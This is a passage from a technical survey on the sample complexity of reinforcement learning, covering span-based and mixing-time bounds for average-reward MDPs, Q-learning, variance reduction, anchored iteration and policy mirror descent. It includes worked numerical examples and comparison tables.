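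The upper bound comes from solving a discounted problem with an effective horizon of 12(B + H)/ε. In the three-state example, the risky action has the higher discounted value until the horizon reaches 1,001 steps, so with a shorter horizon even a learner that knew all the probabilities would choose the wrong policy. With the longer horizon, the B steps before the process settles hardly affect the average. After that, the process stays in a group of states that share the same optimal gain, where H is enough.

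Permanent outcomes also make the variance of the return large, since one random move can decide between earning 1 forever and earning nothing. But this uncertainty lasts only B steps on average. Over the transient steps, the weights on the one-step standard deviations add up to at most B instead of 1/(1−γ), so their discounted sum there is at most √(2B)/(1−γ). Zurek and Chen combine this with a bound for the recurrent states and show that

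SA(B + H)/((1−γ)²ε²)

samples are enough for a discounted problem, up to logarithms, if 1/(1−γ) and ε are respectively at least and at most B + H. Setting the discounted error to B + H and the horizon to 12(B + H)/ε then gives the average-reward bound. The growth with the square of the horizon doesn't contradict the cubic lower bound, which lets the hard problem change with γ. In the planted-action family from that proof, B is itself about 1/(1−γ), and the product is cubic again.

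A simulator matters more here than in the other settings. A learner that must act in the world can fall into a bad group of states on its first try and never get out, so no algorithm can guarantee it a good average. With a simulator, the learner can sample the action that leads there as often as it likes and then return a policy that avoids it.

Later papers study the multichain setting and the transient time. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound of order SAB/(ε²ζ²) when the policy must also satisfy a constraint, where ζ measures how much room the constraint leaves. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) bounds the samples needed to evaluate a single policy in terms of a different measure, the expected time to reach a state drawn at random from the long-run distribution of a recurrent group.

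## How many samples does average-reward learning need if the span is known?

In a weakly communicating problem, a learner that knows the bias span H needs about H/ε² draws per state-action pair, or SAH/ε² samples in total. In the standard method, the discounted reduction, the learner picks a discount factor close to 1, solves the discounted problem and uses the resulting policy to maximize the average reward. The first analyses of this method gave H/ε³ draws per pair. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 draws per pair instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

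### From a discounted value to an average

Suppose a shop earns 0.38 per step. It can move to a better site, where it would earn 0.5 per step, but the move takes 20 steps with no earnings. It can return to the old site at once, so no decision is permanent. Moving maximizes the average reward. The shop forgoes 0.5 per step for 20 steps during the move, so H = 10. But staying has the higher discounted value until the effective horizon exceeds about 73 steps.

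The horizon needed in general follows from two facts. The first is that a policy's gain equals 1−γ times an average of its discounted values. This comes from averaging both sides of V = r + γPV over the policy's long-run state distribution. The average of r is the gain ρ, and V and PV have the same average v̄ because the distribution doesn't change from one step to the next. So v̄ = ρ + γv̄, which gives ρ = (1−γ)v̄. For example, the machine that breaks down works 5/6 of the time, and at γ = 0.9 its values are 8.59 and 7.03. Their weighted average is 8.33, and a tenth of that is the gain, 0.833. A policy's gain is therefore at least 1−γ times its lowest value.

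The second fact is that V*(s) is at least ρ*/(1−γ) − H in every state. Shift the bias h so that its largest value is zero, and let W(s) = ρ*/(1−γ) + h(s). Putting W into the right-hand side of the discounted Bellman equation, with the action that is optimal for the average reward, gives

r + γPW = W − (1−γ)Ph ≥ W,

because h is never positive. Value iteration started from W therefore never goes down, so V* ≥ W, and W is at least ρ*/(1−γ) − H.

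Now let π̂ be a policy that loses at most ε_γ in discounted value from every state. Combining the two facts gives

ρ^π̂ ≥ (1−γ) × (lowest value of π̂) ≥ ρ* − (1−γ)(H + ε_γ).

If the effective horizon is 2H/ε and the discounted accuracy is ε_γ = H, the loss in gain is at most ε. For H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the horizon is 200 steps and the accuracy is 10, where values can be as large as 200. At this horizon, moving the shop is worth 90.5 and staying is worth 76. A policy that stays loses more than 10, so this accuracy is enough to rule it out.

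Such a loose accuracy suffices because small differences in gain add up. A policy whose gain is ε below optimal loses 2H in total reward over a horizon of 2H/ε steps, and temporary differences between states can offset at most H of this loss.

### The first bounds

Discounted approximations of average-reward problems go back to the 1970s, but Jin and Sidford (2021), in *Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs*, were the first to use one to bound the number of samples from a simulator. They assumed that every deterministic policy has a mixing time of at most τ. Under this assumption, 1−γ times the discounted value of any policy is within a constant times (1−γ)τ of its gain. They therefore chose a horizon of order τ/ε and solved the discounted problem to accuracy ε_γ = ε/(1−γ), which is of order τ. The cubic discounted rate then gives

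SA/((1−γ)³ε_γ²) = SA/((1−γ)ε²), which is of order SAτ/ε³.

The best earlier bound was SAτ²/ε², so the new one is smaller only if τ exceeds 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, both bounds give 10,000 draws per state-action pair at τ = 10, but at τ = 100 the earlier bound gives a million and the new one gives 100,000. The reduction also works with oblivious sampling and returns a deterministic policy, whereas the earlier method needed adaptive sampling and a mixing bound for randomized policies as well.

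Jin and Sidford also proved a lower bound of order SAτ/ε² for oblivious sampling. They modified Azar and colleagues' hard discounted problems so that most state-action pairs restart the process with probability of order 1/τ. The restarts keep the mixing time below τ and return the process to many different states with a choice of actions. A good policy has to choose correctly in a constant fraction of these states. This lower bound settled the dependence on τ, but the upper and lower bounds still differed by a factor of 1/ε.

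A bound in τ makes the number of samples depend on policies that nobody would use. Wang and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by comparing discounted and average rewards for only two policies, the one with the optimal average reward and the near-optimal one that the learner returns. The returned policy's discounted values are close to V*, so if V* has a small span, they do too. This gave a bound of SAH/ε³ for all weakly communicating problems, including those with an infinite mixing time. Their algorithm sets the horizon to 12H/ε and the discounted accuracy to H.

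The reduction needs a discounted theorem that holds for large errors, so these papers relied on Li and colleagues' full-range result from 2020. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem covers discounted errors only up to 1/√(1−γ). At H = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, a horizon of 12H/ε is 120,000 steps, which makes this limit about 346. The reduction uses a discounted error of 1,000.

### Removing a factor of 1/ε

A direct reduction can achieve H/ε² once the discounted bound is tightened. Wang and colleagues had believed that H/ε² was achievable but suspected that it might take a different approach.

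The cubic discounted rate covers problems in which the values of two states can differ by as much as the horizon. In the planted-action family with a horizon of 100, for example, a rewarding state has a value of about 50 and the trap has a value of 0. In the reduction, however, H stays fixed while the horizon grows with 1/ε, and the values of any two states differ by at most 2H. With H = 10 and a horizon of 100, values can be as large as 100, but they differ between states by at most 20.

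In two papers from 2023 and 2024, Zurek and Chen used this to improve the bound on W(s), the variance of the entire discounted return. The earlier bound was 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at a horizon of 100. They divided the run into blocks of H steps and wrote

W(s) = Var[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H) ] + γ^(2H) E[ W(s_H) ].

In the example, the ten rewards in a block sum to between 0 and 10, and the value at the end varies by at most 20. The bracket therefore has a range of at most 30 and a variance of at most 30²/4 = 225. Each further block counts 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 times as much as the one before, so the total variance is at most 225/(1−0.818), or about 1,240. Single-step blocks would give about 4,900, because the value's full range of 20 would enter the bound at every step. In general, blocks of H steps reduce the variance bound to the order of H/(1−γ), provided the horizon is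 at least H.

The number of draws per pair is about W/((1−γ)ε_γ²), so the discounted problem needs on the order of

SAH/((1−γ)²ε_γ²)

samples. Setting 1−γ = ε/H and ε_γ = H turns this into SAH/ε². For a fixed MDP, then, the cost of discounted learning grows with the square of the horizon once the horizon exceeds H. As before, this doesn't contradict the cubic lower bound. For horizons shorter than H, the cubic upper bound is the better one.

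The block argument applies directly to the true optimal policy. The empirical optimal policy is harder to handle, since its true values might differ widely between states. These values are within x of V*, where x is the policy's loss, so their span is at most 2H + x. Zurek and Chen use this to derive an inequality of the form x ≤ b√(H + x), which bounds x.

In 2026 Zurek and Chen replaced the blocks with a shorter calculation. Subtract the lowest value from V and call the result U, which lies between zero and the span of V. Let v(s) again be the variance of the next state's value. Using the Bellman equation to rewrite γPU gives

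γ²v(s) ≤ γ²PU²(s) − U²(s) + 2U(s).

Now add this up along a run with weights γᵗ. The first term contributes U² for the next state with weight γᵗ⁺², and one step later the second term subtracts it with the larger weight γᵗ⁺¹. These two terms therefore add up to at most zero. The remaining term gives

E[ v(s₀) + γv(s₁) + γ²v(s₂) + … ] ≤ 2 × (span of V)/(γ²(1−γ)).

This has the same order, H/(1−γ), and applies at any horizon.

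### The mixing-time version and its experiments

Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, independently found the same looseness in the discounted bound. They assumed uniform mixing, which makes the span of every policy's values at most of order τ, so they did not have to treat the empirical policy separately. Their sample bound of SAτ/ε² was the first to match Jin and Sidford's lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

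The span-based bound is stronger because H is at most a constant times τ and can be far smaller. In the earlier sticky cycle, τ is 347 and H is 0.5. At ε = 0.1, the formula in τ gives 34,700 draws per pair, while the formula in H gives 100, even with H rounded up to 1. Unlike τ, the span also depends on the rewards, so if every reward is zero, H is zero however slowly the process mixes.

Wang, Blanchet and Glynn tested their bound on a family of hard MDPs from their earlier work. They used the minorization time in place of τ. This is the smallest ratio m/q such that the state distributions after m steps, from all starting states, share a common part of weight q. The two times are equal up to constant factors.

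The first experiment measured the error in the estimated optimal gain, whose true value was 0.5, at different sample sizes, using 300 replications. On a log-log plot, the error fell with a slope of about −1/2 for the new algorithm and about −1/3 for Jin and Sidford's. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the error by a factor of 10 with the new algorithm and by 4.6 with the old one. Both algorithms solve an empirical MDP with slightly perturbed rewards, so the difference probably comes from the discount factor. Under the older analysis, the error for n draws is of order (τ/n)^(1/3), so the horizon τ/ε grows only with the cube root of n. The error from discounting then shrinks like n^(−1/3), which matches the measured slope. Under the newer analysis, the horizon grows with √n, so this error shrinks like 1/√n.

 

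The second experiment varied the minorization time from 10 to 1,000 and increased the sample size in proportion. The average error stayed roughly constant, as expected if the required sample size grows linearly with the minorization time. The sample sizes were 4,500 and 18,000 times the minorization time. The algorithm's formula prescribes at least 341 million times, even without its logarithmic factor, so its constants are far larger than necessary here. Both experiments measured the error in the estimated gain, not the loss of the returned policy, and both used a single family of problems.

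### Theorem 4.2

All these bounds contained a logarithm of the horizon or of 1/ε. The horizon in the reduction grows with the number of samples n, so these bounds make the error shrink like √(log n / n) instead of 1/√n. Zurek and Chen removed the extra logarithm in 2026 with residual bracketing, which keeps the horizon out of the logarithm in the discounted bound.

Write L for log(8SA/δ). Their discounted bound, multiplied by 1−γ, and the error from the reduction together limit the loss in gain to

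96√(HL/n) + 704L/((1−γ)n) + 2(1−γ)H.

The first term doesn't depend on the discount factor. The second grows with the horizon and the third shrinks with it. Theorem 4.2 sets the horizon to √(nH/L), which makes all three proportional to √(HL/n). The constants add up to 802, so with probability at least 1−δ the loss is at most

802 √( H log(8SA/δ) / n ).

This bound holds for every weakly communicating MDP whose span is at most H. It covers all policies, including randomized ones, whose discounted value in the empirical MDP is within 1/((1−γ)n) of the optimum. It doesn't require perturbing the rewards. The same bound applies to the error of (1−γ)V̂* as an estimate of the optimal gain.

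With 100 states, 10 actions, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 7.7 billion draws per state-action pair and a horizon of 80,200 steps. The number of draws is this large mostly because of the choice of horizon. For a given n, shortening the horizon by a factor of √352 (about 19) balances the second and third terms and lowers the constant from 802 to 171. The requirement then falls to about 350 million draws per pair, with a horizon of roughly 910 steps. Zurek and Chen note that a different horizon might improve the constant.

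### The matching lower bound

The lower bound in Theorem 4.4 uses problems similar to those of Wang and colleagues, who joined about S/3 slow two-state components, of the kind described earlier, into one MDP. A tree of unrewarded states connects the components, with actions that move deterministically up or down a branch. The tree keeps the diameter small because a learner can move between any two components in about 2 log S/log A steps plus the time needed to leave a non-rewarding state.

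When ε = 0.05 and D′ = 100, an ordinary action in the base problem leaves the rewarding state with probability 0.014, and the first action leaves it with probability 0.01. Always using an ordinary action in one component gives a gain of 0.5, and always using the first action gives 0.583. Each alternative problem lowers the probability for one other action in one component to 0.006, which raises that action's gain to 0.7. A good policy must use this action in the alternative problem and avoid it in the base problem. The learner therefore has to tell the two problems apart, and only draws from that state-action pair can help.

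Zurek and Chen build SA/4 such problems with diameter at most 5D, where D is at least log(S/2)/log(A/2). Take ε ≤ 1/4 and δ ≤ 1/4. An oblivious algorithm that loses at most ε/32 in gain on each of them, with probability at least 1−δ, needs at least

(SA/8) × (D/ε²) × log( SA/(8δ) )

samples. Since H never exceeds the diameter, this is also a lower bound for problems with a bounded span. Together with Theorem 4.2, it settles the minimax rate for oblivious sampling at SAH log(SA/δ)/ε² up to a constant factor, which Zurek and Chen state for H ≥ 1.

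The theorem adds the factor SA inside the logarithm. It also covers algorithms that return randomized policies, whereas the proof by Wang and colleagues assumes a deterministic one. A randomized policy can divide its choices among several candidate actions, so the new proof needs a more elaborate rule for inferring the planted action from the policy. The older bound is stronger in one respect, because it covers adaptive learners, though only with log(1/δ).

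| Result | Constant used | Order of draws per pair | Inside the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Sidford, upper | Mixing time τ | τ/ε³ | SA/(εδ) |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022, upper | Span H | H/ε³ | SA/(εδ) |
| Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, upper | Mixing time τ | τ/ε² | SA, δ, τ and ε |
| Zurek and Chen, 2024, upper | Span H | H/ε² | SAH/(εδ) |
| Zurek and Chen, 2026, upper | Span H | H/ε² | SA/δ |
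| Jin and Sidford, lower | Mixing time τ | τ/ε² | No logarithm |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022, lower | Diameter D | D/ε² | 1/δ |
| Zurek and Chen, 2026, lower | Diameter D | D/ε² | SA/δ |

The constants differ even more than in the discounted case. Theorem 4.4 covers only losses up to 1/128, so it doesn't apply at ε = 0.1. For a loss of 0.005 with 100 states, 10 actions, D = 3 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 115 draws per pair. The diameter in this example is at most 15, and Theorem 4.2 with H = 15 requires 4.6 trillion.

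### What the learner uses H for

With a fixed budget of n draws per pair, the learner uses H only to choose the discount factor. It collects the draws, builds the empirical MDP and plans in the same way whatever H is. The reward perturbation in Zurek and Chen's earlier algorithm doesn't depend on H either, because its size is (1−γ)H/6, which equals ε/72 when 1−γ = ε/(12H). A learner that starts from a target ε instead of a budget also needs H to work out how many draws are enough.

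The learner can use any upper bound on the span, but a looser bound means more samples. If the true span is 10 and the bound is 100, both the horizon and the prescribed number of samples are ten times as large as they would be with the exact span.

A value of H that is too low can make the method fail. Suppose the shop owner is told that H = 3 and uses the horizon 2H/ε, which is 60 steps at ε = 0.1. Moving is then worth 21.4 and staying 22.8, so the optimal policy in the discounted problem is to stay. This is the wrong policy and loses 0.12 per step, and no number of samples will correct it.

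## Can algorithms that store no model match these bounds?

Algorithms that store no model, called model-free, can match these bounds for discounted rewards if ε is at most about 1/√(1−γ). For average rewards, the best of them still need about H times as many samples as the plug-in approach. Model-free algorithms keep an estimate of Q*(s, a) for each state-action pair, rather than a table of frequencies, and discard each sample after using it. In *Truncated Variance Reduced Value Iteration*, Jin, Karmarkar and colleagues (2024) count an algorithm as model-free if its memory is of order SA, up to logarithms.

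### What it costs to keep a model

The empirical MDP has at most S²A non-zero entries, and never more than the number of samples. In the running example, with 100 states and 10 actions, that is at most 100,000 entries, compared with 1,000 action values, and both fit easily in a modern computer's memory. With a million states, ten actions and a hundred samples per state-action pair, the empirical MDP can have a billion non-zero entries, compared with ten million action values.

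Planning takes time too. In the running example at ε = 10, the optimal rate requires 10⁴ draws per pair. According to Jin and Karmarkar's comparison of earlier methods, the fastest planners that avoided linear programming needed on the order of 1/(1−γ)³ = 10⁶ operations per pair, so the learner would spend far more time planning than sampling.

One clear advantage of a model, as Chen and colleagues point out, is that a learner can reuse it for new tasks without collecting more data. If the rewards change, the old action values are of little use.

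### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, is the best-known model-free method. In its synchronous form, each round draws one next state s′ for every pair and updates all the estimates at once:

Q_new(s, a) = (1−η) Q(s, a) + η [ r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum is over actions a′. The bracket is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with a single draw in place of the average over next states. The step size η, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the new draw. Large steps quickly erase a bad starting guess but leave the estimates noisy. Small steps average over many draws but take a long time to erase the starting guess.

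Setting η = 1/t in round t gives every round equal weight, including the early ones, whose estimates were poor. For a single state that leads back to itself, the error then shrinks like t^(−(1−γ)). Halving the error at γ = 0.99 therefore takes about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, rounds. With η = 1/(1+(1−γ)t), it takes 100 rounds.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that Q-learning with this kind of schedule, or with a suitable constant step, estimates Q* to within ε ≤ 1 using about

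SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²)

samples. The best earlier bounds grew with the fifth power of the horizon. The new one is still a factor of 1/(1−γ) above the plug-in rate, which means 10⁸ draws per pair instead of 10⁶ in the running example at ε = 1. For ε above 1, their bound falls only in proportion to 1/ε.

The result applies to the estimate of Q*, not to the policy. A greedy policy can magnify errors in that estimate, so guaranteeing an ε-optimal policy from this result takes a number of samples that grows with the sixth power of the horizon.

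### Why overestimation costs a factor of the horizon

When each state has only one action, the update contains no maximum, and Q-learning reduces to temporal difference learning, which evaluates a fixed policy. Li and colleagues show that the number of samples this needs grows only at the cubic rate. The extra factor with more actions arises because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is right on average.

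Their lower bound uses an MDP with four states. One gives no reward and has no exit, and another gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The remaining two also give 1 per step, but each step has a small probability of leading to the zero-reward state. One of these two has a single action, and the other has two identical actions. At γ = 0.99, that probability is 0.0034 and both states have a value of 75.

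In a rough calculation with a constant step of 10⁻⁴, the estimates for the two identical actions typically differ by about 0.03, so the larger one exceeds their average by about 0.017. Both updates use the larger one, so the excess enters both estimates and feeds into the next round, where the maximum adds a little more. The total grows until discounting and the risk of falling offset these additions, at about 74 times the original excess, or 1.3. In the state with one action, errors in both directions partly cancel, and the typical error is only 0.26.

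The fourth power follows from the same calculation. The bias is of order √(η/(1−γ)³), so keeping it below ε requires a step of order (1−γ)³ε². The effect of the starting guess takes about 1/((1−γ)η) rounds to fade, which is 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) at that step size. With one action, the error is only of order √η/(1−γ), so the step can be larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ) and the number of rounds is smaller by the same factor.

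Li and colleagues prove the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, for every constant step size η and every schedule of the form 1/(1+c(1−γ)t), with all estimates starting at zero. Tuning η or c therefore cannot bring plain Q-learning's sample requirement below this bound, but a different update might.

### Estimate once, then correct

Value iteration with fresh samples in every round wastes most of them. Suppose the current values V₀ are within u of V*, and the goal is to halve this error. Each round must estimate the average next-state value PV to within about (1−γ)u, which takes about 1/((1−γ)⁴u²) draws per pair by Hoeffding's inequality. Halving the error takes about 1/(1−γ) rounds, so the total is about 1/((1−γ)⁵u²) draws per pair, or 10¹⁰ in the running example at u = 1.

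Variance reduction avoids the repetition by splitting the average in two:

PV = PV₀ + P(V − V₀).

The learner estimates the first part accurately once and keeps the result as a reference. Only the second part changes from round to round, and its entries are at most about u. Estimating it to within (1−γ)u therefore takes about (u/((1−γ)u))² = 1/(1−γ)² draws, however small u is. In the example, the reference takes 10⁸ draws per pair, and the corrections take 10⁴ in each of 100 rounds, or 10⁶ in total. The learner then makes the improved values the new reference and halves the error again.

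Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process*, combined this with the total-variance argument, which lowers the cost of the reference to 1/((1−γ)³u²), or 10⁶ draws per pair. Up to logarithms, the total is

SA [ 1/((1−γ)³ε²) + 1/(1−γ)³ ].

When ε is below 1, the first term dominates and the algorithm is optimal. It stores on the order of SA numbers, and its running time is proportional to the number of samples.

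It also returns a policy without the usual loss from the greedy step. Sidford and colleagues lower each estimate by its likely error, so that the stored values V and policy π satisfy, with high probability,

V(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) in every state.

Applying this inequality repeatedly gives V ≤ V^π, so the policy is ε-optimal if V is within ε of V*. The condition rules out the earlier estimate of 99.6 for an action that earns nothing, because 0 + 0.99 × 99.6 is only 98.6.

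The constants are no smaller than those for the plug-in approach. The proof suggests a factor of 8,192 for the reference sample. In the running example, seven halvings reduce the error from 100 to 0.78, and at δ = 0.05 the last halving alone would take about 40 billion draws per pair.

Wainwright (2019), in *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal*, put the same idea into the Q-learning update. Write T(Q) for the bracket in that update and Q̄ for the reference. Each new round then uses

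Q_new = (1−η) Q + η [ T(Q) − T(Q̄) + (average of T(Q̄) over a large separate sample) ].

The first two terms use the same draw, so most of their noise cancels. In the four-state example, the next state in an ordinary update is worth either 75 or 0, and the update's noise has a standard deviation of 4.3. If the reference value is 74, the difference is 1 or 0, and the standard deviation falls to 0.057. The overestimation also shrinks, because the noise caused it.

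Wainwright's algorithm estimates Q* at the cubic rate, up to logarithms, but its guarantee doesn't extend to the greedy policy. *Variance-Reduced Cascade Q-learning* (Boveiri and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2024) adds a second form of variance reduction and also reaches the minimax rate for estimating Q*. When there is only one action, the algorithm also adapts to the difficulty of the particular problem.

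### Smaller corrections for larger errors

The term 1/(1−γ)³ in the bound of Sidford and colleagues comes from the draws needed for the corrections. It doesn't shrink as ε grows, so at ε = 10 their algorithm still needs about 10⁶ draws per pair, a hundred times the optimal number.

Jin and colleagues reduced this term to 1/(1−γ)² with two changes. Their algorithm estimates only the change since the previous round, P(Vᵢ − Vᵢ₋₁), and adds it to a running total. It also caps the rise in any state's value in one round at (1−γ)u.

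The cap doesn't slow worst-case convergence, because value iteration is only guaranteed to reduce an error of u to γu in one round, an improvement of exactly (1−γ)u. Without the cap, a single state's value could change by about u in each round, and the running total would be no more accurate than before.

With m draws per pair in each round, each estimated change has an error of at most about (1−γ)u/√m. These errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so their sum over 1/(1−γ) rounds grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Keeping the sum below a fixed fraction of (1−γ)u requires m of order 1/(1−γ). In the example, each of the 100 rounds now needs 100 draws per pair instead of 10,000.

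The resulting bound,

SA [ 1/((1−γ)³ε²) + 1/(1−γ)² ],

is optimal up to logarithms for ε up to 1/√(1−γ), which is 10 in the example. The same method speeds up planning when the model is known. It takes on the order of 1/(1−γ)² operations per pair, plus one for each non-zero table entry, so plug-in learners benefit from it as well.

In the running example, only algorithms that store a model have been proved optimal when the number of draws per state-action pair is between 100 and 10,000. Chen and colleagues call it an important open question whether a model-free method can be optimal in every regime and still keep its memory advantage. They answer it for the task of evaluating a fixed policy by extending the guarantee for temporal difference learning to every ε up to 1/(1−γ).

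### Average rewards

The discounted reduction works with any discounted algorithm that returns a good policy. Using a horizon of order H/ε and a discounted error of H, the bound of Jin and colleagues becomes

SA ( H/ε³ + H²/ε² ).

With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 20,000 draws per pair, compared with 1,000 for the plug-in approach. *Sharper Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang and Xie, 2023) uses reference values to obtain a bound of SAH²/ε² + S²AH/ε. This has no 1/ε³ term, but its second term grows with the square of the number of states. For plain Q-learning, *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) gives a larger bound of SAH³/ε³, or a million draws per pair at the same H and ε. It also shows that if M learners pool their estimates, each needs only 1/M as many samples.

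Primal-dual methods avoid discounting. They treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses long-run frequencies μ(s, a) for the state-action pairs and the other chooses a number h(s) for each state. The first tries to maximize, and the second to minimize,

Σ μ(s, a) [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s) ].

If μ isn't a possible set of long-run frequencies, visits into some state don't equal visits out of it, and the second player can exploit the imbalance by changing h there. At the solution, the sum equals the optimal gain and h is a bias function. A single draw of s′ gives an unbiased estimate of the bracket. Stochastic mirror descent uses these estimates to raise the frequencies of pairs with large brackets through multiplicative updates, and it adjusts h in small additive steps. The final policy chooses actions in proportion to μ(s, a).

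*Primal-Dual π Learning* (Wang, 2017) analyzes such a method, but its bound also depends on how unevenly policies can visit the states. Jin and Sidford removed that dependence in 2020 and obtained a bound of SAτ²/ε², where τ is the uniform mixing time. The τ is squared because a single estimate of the bracket can be off by about τ, and averaging errors of that size down to ε takes τ²/ε² draws. Their algorithm needs τ in advance to limit the range of h.

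### Anchored iteration

Value iteration without a discount factor can fail to converge. In the earlier cycle, which alternates between a state earning 1 and a state earning nothing, the values start at (0, 0) and become (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The difference between the two states' values keeps alternating between 1 and 0 and never reaches the true bias difference of 0.5.

Halpern's anchored iteration, a general method for finding fixed points, pulls each result back toward the starting point V₀:

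V_k = (1−β_k) V₀ + β_k T(V_{k−1}), with β_k = k/(k+2),

where T is now the undiscounted Bellman update. In the cycle, the difference becomes 1/3, 1/3, 2/5, 2/5, 3/7 and so on, and reaches 0.495 after 99 rounds. Another update would then raise the two values by 0.505 and 0.495, close to the gain of 0.5.

The learner can also use these increases to decide when to stop. If one exact update raises every state's value by at least l and at most u, the optimal gain is at most u and the greedy policy's gain is at least l. The greedy policy's gain is therefore within u − l of optimal, and the learner can estimate u − l without knowing H.

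Lee, Bravo and Cominetti (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring*, combined anchoring with running totals of estimated changes, much as Jin and colleagues do for discounted problems. The gap u − l shrinks like H/k, so about H/ε rounds are enough. The change in round k also has a span of order H/k. The algorithm takes a number of draws roughly proportional to k times the square of that span, divided by ε². Adding these up over all rounds gives

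SAH²/ε²

samples, up to logarithms, for every weakly communicating MDP. This is a factor of H above the plug-in rate, but the algorithm measures the spans as it goes and doesn't need H as an input.

The number of draws depends heavily on whether the algorithm keeps running totals. *Stochastic Halpern Iteration in Normed Spaces and Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Bravo and Contreras, 2026) analyzes a version that instead takes a fresh batch of draws in each round. Errors from about 1/ε rounds can add up, so each round must be accurate to about ε². That takes 1/ε⁴ draws per round and 1/ε⁵ in total. The paper's method for average rewards also requires no prior knowledge of the problem's constants.

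### Policy mirror descent

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy gradually. A critic first estimates Q^π(s, a). For average rewards, this is the expected total reward above the gain after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy π. One common form of policy mirror descent then multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ^π(s, a)) and rescales the probabilities, so that better actions become more likely.

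Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, reduced the cost of the critic. Simulating a run from every state-action pair takes on the order of τ³/ε² draws per pair, because the total reward over a run of about τ steps has a variance of up to τ² and each run costs τ draws. Their critic simulates runs only from each state. It then takes about τ²/ε² single draws from each pair and averages the estimated biases of the next states. This brings the total to

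(Sτ³ + SAτ²)/ε².

With S = 100, A = 10 and τ = 10, that is a fifth of the cost of starting runs from every pair.

The learner has to repeat this for a sequence of policies, which adds a factor of χ³. χ bounds how many times more often an optimal policy visits any state than the current policy does. If an optimal policy spends half its time in a state that the current one visits 1% of the time, χ is at least 50 and χ³ at least 125,000. The analysis also assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state.

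Arda and Eryilmaz prove that no critic can do better in the worst case, even with adaptive sampling. Any algorithm that estimates Q^π to within ε for every state-action pair needs on the order of (Sτ³ + SAτ²)/ε² samples on some MDP. This bound applies to every policy-gradient method that needs a critic this accurate for every policy, but not to methods that can use a less accurate one. The plug-in approach needs only SAτ/ε² samples because the discounted reduction never requires such precise action values.

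The table gives the order of each bound, omitting logarithmic factors. Every method also needs a failure probability and either a target accuracy or a sample budget.

| Method | What it returns | Draws per pair | Numbers stored | Constants it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, discounted | Policy, any ε | 1/((1−γ)³ε²) | Up to S²A | γ |
| Q-learning | Q*, ε up to 1 | 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | SA | γ, for the step size |
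| Variance-reduced Q-learning | Q*, ε up to 1 | 1/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA | γ, for the step size |
| Variance-reduced value iteration | Policy, ε below 1 | 1/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA | γ, for the sample sizes |
| Truncated version | Policy | 1/((1−γ)³ε²) + 1/(1−γ)² | SA | γ, for the cap and sample sizes |
| Plug-in, average reward | Policy | H/ε² | Up to S²A | H, for the horizon |
| Primal-dual mirror descent, 2020 | Policy | τ²/ε² | SA | τ, for the range of h |
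| Reference values, Zhang and Xie | Policy | H²/ε² + SH/ε | SA | H, for the horizon |
| Anchored iteration with running totals | Policy | H²/ε² | SA | None |
| Policy mirror descent | Policy | (τ² + τ³/A)χ³/ε² | SA | τ for the critic, χ for its accuracy |

Policy mirror descent needs a bound on χ only to set how accurate the critic must be and how long to run. The step sizes don't require χ, since doubling them every iteration is enough.

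For a million states, ten actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the plug-in approach would take about 10¹⁰ samples and might have to store nearly as many table entries. Anchored iteration would take ten times as many samples but store only a few numbers for each of the ten million state-action pairs. The known lower bounds, of order SAD/ε², assume no limit on memory, so it remains unclear from them whether an algorithm that stores so little must use the extra factor of H in samples.

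## What fails, and what still works, when the span is unknown?

A learner that doesn't know H can still find a near-optimal policy, but the first methods for doing so have weaker guarantees than H/ε² draws per state-action pair. Their bounds either grow faster with H or replace H with a larger quantity, such as the diameter D or the mixing time τ.

In the discounted reduction, a guess for H that is k times too large costs k times as many samples, or raises the guaranteed loss by a factor of √k if the number of draws is fixed. A guess H′ that is k times too small voids the guarantee, because the horizon is then only 2H′/ε and even a learner that knew every transition probability could lose up to

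(1−γ)H = εH/(2H′) = kε/2.

With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, that is 0.5, and more data can't reduce it while the horizon stays the same. No value of H is always large enough, because slowing down a two-state machine can make its span as large as we like.

### Why the learner can't estimate H first

An obvious remedy is to spend some samples on estimating H and then run the reduction. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, proved that no function of S, A and H limits the number of samples this takes. Their example has three states:

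- State 1 earns 0.5 per step on average for as long as the learner stays there.
- State 2 earns R per step on average for as long as the learner stays there.
- State 3 earns nothing and leads to state 2 with a small probability p at each step.

From states 2 and 3, the learner can move to state 1 in one unrewarded step. To get from state 1 to state 2, it must take an unrewarded step to state 3 and wait there.

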